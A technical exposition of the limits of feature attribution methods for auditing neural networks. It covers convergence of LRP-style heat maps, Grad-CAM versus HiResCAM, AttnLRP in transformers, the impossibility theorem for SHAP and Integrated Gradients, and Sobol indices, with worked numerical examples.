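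A rank-one matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$, so the pattern is always $c$, and $v$ affects only its size and sign. Rescaling the heat map removes the size.

Three small matrices show the effect:

$$Z_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad Z_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad Z_3=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.4\\0.1&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

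Start with one unit of relevance on class A, $v=(1,0)$, or on class B, $v=(0,1)$, and multiply by $Z_3$ first.

| After multiplying by | Map for class A | Map for class B | Gap in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_3$ | $(0.90,\,0.10)$ | $(0.40,\,0.60)$ | 0.50 |
| $Z_2$ | $(0.56,\,0.44)$ | $(0.36,\,0.64)$ | 0.20 |
| $Z_1$ | $(0.568,\,0.432)$ | $(0.508,\,0.492)$ | 0.06 |

The two classes started with opposite relevance and ended with nearly the same map. Ten layers that each multiply the gap by 0.4 would reduce it to about 0.0001 of its original size. Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ also has columns that sum to one, but applying it twice gives $(5,-4)$ for class A and $(-4,5)$ for class B.

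The $z^+$ rule conserves relevance, so the columns of its matrices sum to one. The general theorem does not require this, but the conclusion about heat maps depends on it. For example, the powers of the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ satisfy the theorem's premises and approach rank one after rescaling, but the angle between their two columns approaches 45 degrees, so the pattern still depends on $v$. When columns sum to one and every pair of columns overlaps, each layer shrinks the gap between any two heat maps.

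Sixt and colleagues note that fully connected layers meet the premises, but convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, meet them less well. If each filter covers a single location, relevance never moves between locations, so the pattern converges only within each location. Overlapping filters spread relevance across locations, but convergence over the whole image is slower.

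The theorem covers only some of the methods that people use.

| Method | Does the pattern converge? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule, also used by Excitation Backpropagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition | yes | theorem |
| LRP with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | yes | experiment |
| PatternAttribution, which weights signals by patterns estimated from data | yes | experiment |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet | yes | experiment, and a separate theorem for Guided Backpropagation |
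| Basic LRP rule, gradient times input | no | signed matrices |
| DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input | no | experiment |

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by putting random relevance at the top of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and comparing the resulting patterns further down. The converging methods generally reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Even in a six-layer network, the typical similarity under the $z^+$ rule was within a millionth of 1. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other, and it converged only when the researchers removed that influence.

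A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the final layers then affected how strongly the map highlighted each area, but not which details stood out within it. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image.

Suppose the early layers of two medical classifiers detect a watermark in the same way, but only one classifier's final layer uses it. A converged map looks the same for both. If the watermark is dark on the map, that reflects how the early layers pass relevance down and is almost no evidence of whether the decision depends on the watermark.

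### Maps that reproduce the image

Whether Guided Backpropagation blocks a signal depends on the signal, so the method is not a product of fixed matrices. Nie and colleagues explain its behaviour using a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, whose weights are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. With enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

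The reason is geometric. Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w$ a random filter whose entries have standard deviation $c$. The filter fires only if it points to the same side as $y$, so on average

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1(w^\top y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters that fired, using only positive weights, and so recovers the direction of the image patch $y$. The ordinary gradient also uses negative weights, which cancel the positive ones and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation's formula divides by the length of $y$, so it recovers every patch at the same strength, and the map is more like a locally rescaled copy of the image than an exact one. On the order of a thousand $3\times3\times3$ filters are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1.

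*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the result to other rules that filter out negative terms, including the $z^+$ rule before its final multiplication by the input. It replaces the assumption that the random weights are normally distributed with the weaker assumption that they favour no direction.

Trained weights are not random, and trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues therefore say that the maps of trained networks partially recover the image. They altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly did.

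Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, defend these methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). When they blurred regions of images, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect on the output much better than gradients did. They also point out that later layers cannot use a feature that the early layers do not respond to, so good maps should stay partly the same when the later layers change. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found that LRP ranked genes more faithfully than the other methods it tested, as measured by the effect of masking those genes.

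These results are compatible with the theorem. In a photograph of a single object, the pixels that strongly activate the early layers are often the ones that matter for the class, so a map that barely reflects the later layers can still rank pixels well. The watermark example is different because the two models differ only in the later layers.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory often cited in support of LRP, does not solve this problem. It approximates each layer around a reference point. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove that the theory can justify any explanation if this point may vary with the input.

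### Class activation maps

Class activation maps avoid the long chain of matrices by stopping at a late convolutional layer, usually the last. There, each filter $v$ produces a grid of activations $B^{(v)}$, and each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a region of the image. Grad-CAM, the best-known version for general networks, averages the output's gradient over each grid to get one weight per filter:

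$$\alpha_v=\frac1{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial B^{(v)}_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v\alpha_vB^{(v)}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. Because $\alpha_v$ is the same at every location, the map cannot show where later layers use a filter's activation and where they ignore it. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each activation by its own gradient, then adding the products across filters. The table compares the two methods for a single filter with an activation of 2 at the top of the image and 5 at the bottom.

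| Output | Gradient (top, bottom) | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4B_{\text{top}}$ | $(4,\,0)$ | $(4,\,10)$ | $(8,\,0)$ |
| $4B_{\text{top}}-4B_{\text{bottom}}$ | $(4,\,-4)$ | $(0,\,0)$ | $(8,\,-20)$ |

In the first row, Grad-CAM gives its highest score to the location that the model does not use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that this is to be expected in a simple random network, and summarised the work in an extended abstract at the IJCAI conference in 2025. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest activation in each small square) and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the output, apart from a strip near the boundary. All other weights are independent draws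 from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V>20$, the expected Grad-CAM score at location $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{GC}_{ij}]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert ,$$

where $m$ is the image patch at that location and the grid measures $h\times w$ before pooling and $h'\times w'$ after. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the unusable half.

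This result concerns an average over random networks. For fixed filters, the weighted sum inside the final ReLU is normal with mean zero, so it is positive in half of the draws. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which makes the average positive.

The researchers also trained a version of VGG-16 whose output could not depend on the bottom 24% of the image. It classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. They made two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. The table shows the size of the map in the unusable part as a percentage of the whole map's size, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

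| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map would score 49 on this measure, so most of the methods favoured the usable part, but they still put heat where the correct amount was zero.

Heat on a location that the model doesn't use can make an auditor miss one that it does. The Grad-CAM map in the first row of the small example becomes $(0.4,\,1)$ when rescaled to a maximum of 1, so an auditor who ignores values below half the maximum discards the only location that the model uses. The second row gives a false negative even without a threshold. Averaging the gradient cancels the positive and negative slopes, which leaves the map blank, as it would be for a model with a constant output. Draelos and Carin give an example from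 a trained network. Its Grad-CAM map suggests that it recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM shows that it also used other parts of the image.

HiResCAM needs one backward pass, like Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin prove that, for networks ending in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's scores at the last convolutional layer add up to the class score, apart from a constant. If the network averages each feature map before the fully connected layer, as ResNet-50 does, the gradient is the same at every location in the map, so the two methods agree.

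The guarantee applies to grid positions, not pixels. Each position draws on a large area of the image, and these areas overlap. In the restricted VGG-16, the enlarged HiResCAM map was zero over 61% of the image, although only 24% was unusable. More than a third of the image therefore scored zero even though the network could use it.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers need additional LRP rules because attention multiplies activations by each other. An attention head's output is $AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the value vectors. CP-LRP treats $A$ as fixed and sends all the relevance to $V$. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between $A$ and $V$, then uses a first-order approximation to pass $A$'s half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

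*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both with leave-one-out, which ablates one input at a time. It shows that splitting relevance equally between two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if $y=x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, then $y=24$. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 for every input in either order.

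The same thing happened in two small attention networks without softmax, which computed the same function of handwritten digits in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at 0.79 with each other and hardly at all with leave-one-out scores.

The researchers then tested BERT, an older language model, on judging whether film reviews were positive. On single sentences, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Skipping the softmax step helped most in the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

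CP-LRP has better average agreement, but it assigns no relevance to whatever determines where a head attends, which is a blind spot for an auditor. Suppose a head reads the values 10 and 0 from two words. A trigger word in the query position puts 0.9 of the attention on the first word, and any other word would put 0.1 on it. With the trigger, the output is 9, and CP-LRP credits all of it to the first word, as it would if the attention were fixed at 0.9. Replacing the trigger lowers the output to 1. AttnLRP can give the trigger some relevance, but its softmax rule returns zero if all the attention rests on one word, for the same reason that the gradient is zero when attention saturates.

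## SHAP and Integrated Gradients: the impossibility theorem

SHAP and Integrated Gradients deal with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. For the saturated function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, the gradient is zero, but with a baseline of 0 both methods give a score of $f(2)-f(0)=1$. But the baseline also makes the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input, which creates a different blind spot.

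### How the two methods work

Let $x$ be the input, $\mu$ the baseline distribution and $X$ a random draw from it. SHAP starts at $X$, switches the features one at a time to their values in $x$, and records how much the output changes when it switches feature $j$. The score is the average of this change over all orders of switching and all draws of $X$. With $p$ features,

$$\Phi^{\text{SHAP}}_j=\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}},X_{\text{rest}})-f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\Big],$$

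where $S$ is the set of features already switched.

Integrated Gradients instead moves all the features together, in a straight line from $X$ to $x$, and adds up the slope in feature $j$ along the way:

$$\Phi^{\text{IG}}_j=\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\left[(x_j-X_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(X+\alpha(x-X)\big)\,d\alpha\right].$$

People usually compute SHAP with training data as the baseline and Integrated Gradients with a single point.

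The SHAP formula above is the marginal version, which most software computes. A conditional version fills in the missing features with values typical given the known ones. The two versions differ on the copied-feature models from the start, $f_c(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+c(x_1-x_2)$ with $x_1=x_2$ in the data. The marginal score of $x_1$ is $(\tfrac12+c)(x_1-\mathbb E X_1)$. This depends on $c$ because the marginal version runs the models on inputs with $x_1\ne x_2$, which never occur in the data. The conditional version gives $x_1$ half of the total for every $c$.

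### Completeness and linearity

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E\,f(X).$$

It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score it would give that feature if the model were $f_j$ alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

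These properties are attractive because they divide the whole prediction among the features with nothing left over. Together they also determine the scores of every such additive model completely:

$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\,f_j(X_j).$$

This number depends on the value of $f_j$ at the input and its average value over the baseline, not on whether $f_j$ is rising, falling or flat at the input.

### The theorem and its proof

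Suppose an auditor wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. The two candidates are a response curve $g^{(0)}$, such as a flat line, and another curve $g^{(1)}$, such as a steep one. Let $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ be the sets of models that follow each curve in that range. The auditor's rule $h$ turns the scores of all the features into a probability of raising an alarm, which means concluding that the model follows $g^{(1)}$. The rule's guaranteed performance is

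$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of staying silent on a model that should pass, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of an alarm on a model that should not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec}\le1-\mathrm{Sens}.$$

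An auditor who ignores the model and raises an alarm with a fixed probability exactly meets the theorem's bound, so no rule based on these scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some probability on values of the feature that are more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$ but within an interval of possible values around it. Training data almost always satisfy this condition, but a single baseline point may not, for example when the baseline is a black image and the pixel is already black. This exception doesn't help the auditor, because $x_j-X_j$ is then zero and the pixel scores zero in every model.

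The model class must also be rich enough to contain functions that follow $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ near the input and continue in linear pieces outside that range. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any such function if $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ are piecewise linear. Linear models are not rich enough, and both methods recover how their output depends on each feature.

An example with one feature contains the main idea of the proof. Let the baseline be uniform on $(-1,1)$, the input $x=0.1$ and $\delta=0.2$. Draw straight lines through the points

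$$(-1,3),\quad(-0.1,-1),\quad(0.3,3),\quad(1,-1).$$

The middle piece has slope 10, and the function's value at $x$ is 1. Each of the three pieces runs between $-1$ and 3, so each piece averages 1, as does the whole function. The score is therefore $1-1=0$. A constant function also scores zero, so the two functions form a blind spot. Any rule raises an alarm on both with the same probability $q$, so $\mathrm{Sens}\le q\le1-\mathrm{Spec}$.

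The same construction can produce any other score. If the function keeps its middle piece, is flat at $-1$ to the left of it, and continues from $(0.3,3)$ with slope $\beta$, the score is $0.2-0.1225\,\beta$, which takes every real value as $\beta$ varies. For a function that is zero up to 0.3 and then has slope $\beta$, the score is $-0.1225\,\beta$, so a model whose output does not change under small changes in the feature can also have any score. The general proof adjusts an outer slope in the same way for arbitrary curves and baselines, then uses linearity to place the one-feature function in a model with many features. It also covers curves that rise and fall, so a positive score does not show that increasing the feature would increase the output.

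These scores are designed to explain how the output differs from its baseline average. At $x=0.1$ there is no difference, so zero is correct for that purpose. But this doesn't justify using the scores to decide whether a watermark or an applicant's income affects a prediction.

The theorem also concerns scores at a single input. In the example, the score at any input $t$ is $f(t)-1$, which is zero at only three points. An auditor who computed the score across the whole input range could recover the function up to a constant.

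### Cancellation when features interact

With interactions, a feature can score zero on every audit input even though it determines the output on all of them. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(2x_2-1),$$

with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, and suppose that $x_2=1$ on every audit input. The output on these inputs is simply $x_1$.

At the input $(1,1)$, SHAP averages the contribution of $x_1$ over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched. Switching $x_1$ first lowers the output from 0 to $-1$. Switching $x_2$ first leaves the output at 0, and switching $x_1$ next raises it to 1. The two contributions of $x_1$ average to zero. In Integrated Gradients, the slope in $x_1$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path is $2\alpha-1$, which runs from $-1$ to 1 and also averages to zero.

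Both methods therefore give $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The scores at any input $(a,1)$ are 0 and $a$, so testing more inputs with $x_2=1$ does not reveal the role of $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero would reveal it, as would the gradient with respect to $x_1$, which is 1. Changing $x_2$ would also help, since the score of $x_1$ at $(1,\tfrac12)$ is $-\tfrac12$.

For both methods, therefore, a zero score does not prove that the model ignores the feature. If the model does ignore a feature, its Shapley value is zero because every term in the average is zero. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the Integrated Gradients score is zero whenever the function is flat in the feature along the path. But either score can also be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that cancellation is common. For causal Shapley values, a variant based on interventions,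 they found no general condition that rules it out and no evidence of how often it happens.

Exact marginal SHAP scores are always zero for unused features, so a non-zero score proves that the model depends on the feature. Conditional SHAP lacks even this one-way guarantee. In the copied-feature models with $c=-\tfrac12$, it gives $x_1$ a non-zero score although $x_1$ is unused.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients also give non-zero scores to suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a flaw, but it is an advantage for an auditor.

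### Shapley scores that reverse relevance

Other work compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that Shapley values can rank provably irrelevant features above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two binary features and four equally likely inputs.

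| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $-\tfrac12$ |
| 0 | 1 | $\tfrac32$ |
| 1 | 0 | $1$ |
| 1 | 1 | $1$ |

The input to explain is $(1,1)$. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1 whatever $x_2$ is. Under the logical definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, so only $x_1$ is relevant here.

The average output is $\tfrac34$. It becomes 1 after fixing $x_1=1$ and $\tfrac54$ after fixing $x_2=1$, and it is 1 when both are fixed. The SHAP scores are therefore

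$$\Phi_1=\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac54\big)=0,\qquad \Phi_2=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14 .$$

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalises the example by making the first two outputs $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. The score of $x_1$ is still zero and the score of $x_2$ is $\alpha$, so the irrelevant feature can have a score of any size. The outputs when $x_1=0$ have no bearing on why the model outputs 1 when $x_1=1$, but they enter the averages that determine the scores. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous function of two real-valued features with scores of 0 and $\tfrac14$, so the problem does not depend on coarse outputs.

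The zero score for $x_1$ is also a false negative in the functional sense, since changing $x_1$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to $\tfrac32$. The non-zero score for $x_2$ is less clearly an error, because the model does use $x_2$ when $x_1=0$. An auditor asking whether the model ever uses $x_2$ would be right to conclude from this score that it does.

The proposed repair still takes a Shapley average, but it gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, the new scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Adding a feature to a set can never lower the set's value, so no terms in the average can cancel. The exact score is therefore zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant in the logical sense, which makes this a case of exact identification. A feature that matters only for other predictions still scores zero.

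Checking whether a set guarantees the prediction takes too long for complex models, so nuSHAP, the software that implements the repair, checks only a sample of inputs. Its scores describe relevance within that sample, so neither a zero nor a non-zero score is conclusive about the model. In the example, if the sample contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, fixing $x_2=1$ appears to guarantee the prediction, and the irrelevant $x_2$ scores $\tfrac12$. If every sampled input has $x_1=1$, the relevant $x_1$ scores zero.

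Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 when the top five features agree completely. The average ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0 on handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the flower data. The disagreement doesn't show which ranking is better for a given audit, since the two scores measure different things.

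Software can add errors that the exact scores would not have. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on a small spiking network, an average of 47% of the inputs SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the hidden layer. The exact marginal score of such an input is zero, so if the software was estimating marginal scores, these false positives must come from estimating them on samples.

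### From the worst case to trained models

The theorem shows that a blind spot exists, but it might rarely affect trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a result about averages and with experiments.

The result about averages concerns the functions $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $n\ge2$, which are too simple for the main theorem to apply. They draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and ask whether the score at $x=1$ has the same sign as the slope there. Writing $m$ for the baseline average of $X^n$, which lies between $\tfrac12$ and 1, and taking a baseline with mean zero,

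$$\Phi=a(1-m)-1,\qquad f'(1)=na-1 .$$

The signs differ when $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1-m)$. This range always includes the interval from $\tfrac12$ to 2, which has probability 0.286. The paper states the result as an error rate between 25% and 50%.

Someone who always answered "falling" without looking at the score would be wrong at most 2.3 percentage points more often than someone who used it. The result depends on the baseline having mean zero, which the proof assumes but the proposition doesn't state. With a single baseline value of 0.8 and $n=2$, the score has the wrong sign in only about 2% of draws.

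The experiments used three image datasets and five tabular datasets, on topics such as credit approval and the age of abalone. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed scores on twenty test examples. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the true answers, they ran the network on twenty copies of each example, with the feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

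SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros (the mean of the tabular features) than with every feature at its minimum, but it was often close to guessing with either baseline. An auditor could not know in advance which baseline was better. On some tabular tasks, three local methods did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input.

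On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing, so completeness and linearity cannot be the whole explanation. The features were single pixels, and the SHAP software estimated their scores by blocking out groups of pixels. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether the methods can identify an important region, such as a watermark. The experiments on tabular data support the claim that the problem affects ordinary trained networks, although the networks were small.

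### When an explanation carries information

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a score reveals about the model near the input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything useful about the model at all. They start with the models an auditor considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction at the input $x_0$. Of these, they keep only the models that also have the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set of models less flexible.

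They measure flexibility by how well a set $\mathcal G$ of functions can fit random labels $\sigma_i=\pm1$ on $n$ random inputs:

$$R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i).$$

This quantity is the Rademacher complexity. Günther and colleagues prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth with outputs between $-1$ and 1, the marginal SHAP explanation never lowers it, whatever the tree, the input or $n$. The theorem assumes only that the input distribution has a density.

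The proof uses the fact that SHAP at $x_0$ depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. New random inputs almost surely share no coordinate with $x_0$. A deep tree can therefore assign any label to a tiny box around each new input and still produce the required scores through its outputs elsewhere.

The same result holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at $x_0$ exactly for these models. But the function can jump anywhere between two values of a feature, so knowing the feature's contribution at one value gives no information about its contribution at others.

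If the trees have a known maximum depth and the density is positive everywhere, SHAP is informative for all large enough $n$, because a shallow tree cannot fit arbitrary labels and still have the required average.

"Not informative" has a technical meaning here. By completeness, an auditor can calculate the model's average output from the prediction and the SHAP scores, and may well want to know it. The average doesn't count as information under this definition because very flexible models can have that average and still behave in any way on a finite set of inputs.

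Gradients fail the same test if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, but pass if the auditor also knows bounds on the slope and its rate of change. Günther and colleagues do not analyse Integrated Gradients, but they note that it might behave differently because its path crosses more of the input space.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In their experiments, they found the true answers with twenty runs per feature, or about 200 for an example with ten features. By comparison, their SHAP estimates for tabular data could take as many as 50,000 runs per example, because they combined 100 baseline samples with 500 sampled subsets.

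A finite number of runs can miss a narrow spike, so a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The auditor wants to know whether raising $p$ features by up to $\delta$ can raise the output by $\varepsilon$ or leaves it unchanged. The proposed test tries $n$ random increases within this range and gives an alarm only if the output rises for at least one of them, so it never gives a false alarm.

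If the output does rise by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it must also be above its starting value at every point within $\varepsilon/L$ of the peak. These points form a box with sides of $2\varepsilon/L$, so the chance of detecting the effect is

$$1-\left(1-\Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\right)^n .$$

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that may contain a watermark, with $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The box fills $0.4^{10}$ of the region, about one part in 10,000. A 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 runs, close to the paper's figure of roughly 20,000.

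The formula assumes that the whole box lies inside the region. If the effect peaks in a corner, for example when all ten pixels are at their maximum, it can be detected in only $0.2^{10}$ of the region, and the test needs about 22 million runs. In a regular grid, three well-spaced values per feature put every point of the region within $\varepsilon/L$ of a grid point, so $3^{10}=59{,}049$ runs detect the effect with certainty. For a single feature, three runs are enough.

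The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the queries avoids this. In their example, any strategy that never gives a false alarm and detects the effect with 90% probability needs more than 900 runs.

Knowing $L$ does not generally remove the blind spots of SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The function in the one-feature example has no slope steeper than 10, so a limit of $L=10$ would not rule it out. A limit would help only if the baseline were so close to the input that the function had no room to rise and come back down. For a trained network, the auditor rarely knows a useful value of $L$, and an underestimate makes the grid too coarse to guarantee anything.

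## Variance-based scores and the bound that links them to gradients

SHAP and Integrated Gradients score features one input at a time, whereas variance-based scores summarise a model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs. Sobol indices measure an input's share of the variance of the output, while other methods measure how much of the variance of a layer's activations is associated with a concept or a direction. A Sobol index depends on what the whole network does with a feature, but an activation share depends only on how much the feature contributes to the variance in one layer.

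### Splitting the variance of the output

Suppose the inputs $X_1,\dots,X_d$ are independent. Sobol indices come from splitting the function into parts that belong to single inputs, pairs, triples and so on, as described by Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the average output, and every other part averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This condition determines the parts uniquely and makes them uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The part $f_i$, the main effect of input $i$, is the average output at a given value of $x_i$ minus $f_0$.

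The first-order index counts only the main effect, and the total index counts every part that involves the input:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad S_i^T=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\sum_{I\ni i}\mathrm{Var}(f_I).$$

The table gives both indices for two functions of independent inputs that are $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability.

| Function | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_1^T$ | $S_2^T$ |
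|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ | 4/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 5/9 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the three parts have variances 4, 1 and 4. The total indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts toward the total index of each of its inputs. The second row is the XOR example in another notation. The output averages zero over either input when the other is fixed, so neither input has a main effect and all the variance belongs to the interaction.

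First-order indices therefore have a blind spot. The functions $x_3+x_1x_2$ and $x_3+x_2x_4$ have the same first-order index for every input, but only the first uses $x_1$. Including indices for pairs as well would separate these two functions, but would still miss a product of three inputs. The total index includes interactions of every order without listing them, and for $x_1$ it is $\tfrac12$ in the first function and 0 in the second.

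The total index can also be written in terms of interventions. Let $X'$ be the input $X$ with a fresh, independent draw in place of $X_i$. Then

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(X)-f(X'))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

This is a patching experiment that replaces an input with a randomly drawn value and averages the squared effects. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, as they can in an average patching effect. With independent inputs, the total index is zero if and only if $f$ does not depend on $x_i$ over the input distribution, except on inputs that have probability zero.

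The result depends on the inputs being independent. In the copied-feature models $f_c(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+c(x_1-x_2)$, the data always have $x_1=x_2$. No output variance remains once $x_2$ is known, so $x_1$ scores zero for every $c$ when the score is defined as that remaining variance. The swap formula, which replaces $x_1$ alone, gives $(\tfrac12+c)^2$. This score depends on $c$, as it should, but it is not a share of the variance because it can exceed 1, as it does at $c=1$, where it equals 2.25.

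### Dilution by rarity

The exactness result concerns an index of exactly zero, but in practice people use a cut-off. Roustant and colleagues give the example of treating an input as having no influence if its total index is below 5%. This is sensible for engineering problems like theirs, such as finding which uncertain quantities drive a forecast of flood heights, but an auditor looking for rare behaviour has a different problem.

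Suppose a model's output normally has variance 1, and a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs raises it by 100. The trigger adds

$$100^2\times10^{-6}\times(1-10^{-6})\approx0.01$$

to the variance, so its total index is about 1%. An effect a hundred times the usual spread of the output falls well below the cut-off. To reach 5%, the trigger would have to occur about five times in a million inputs, or raise the output by about 229.

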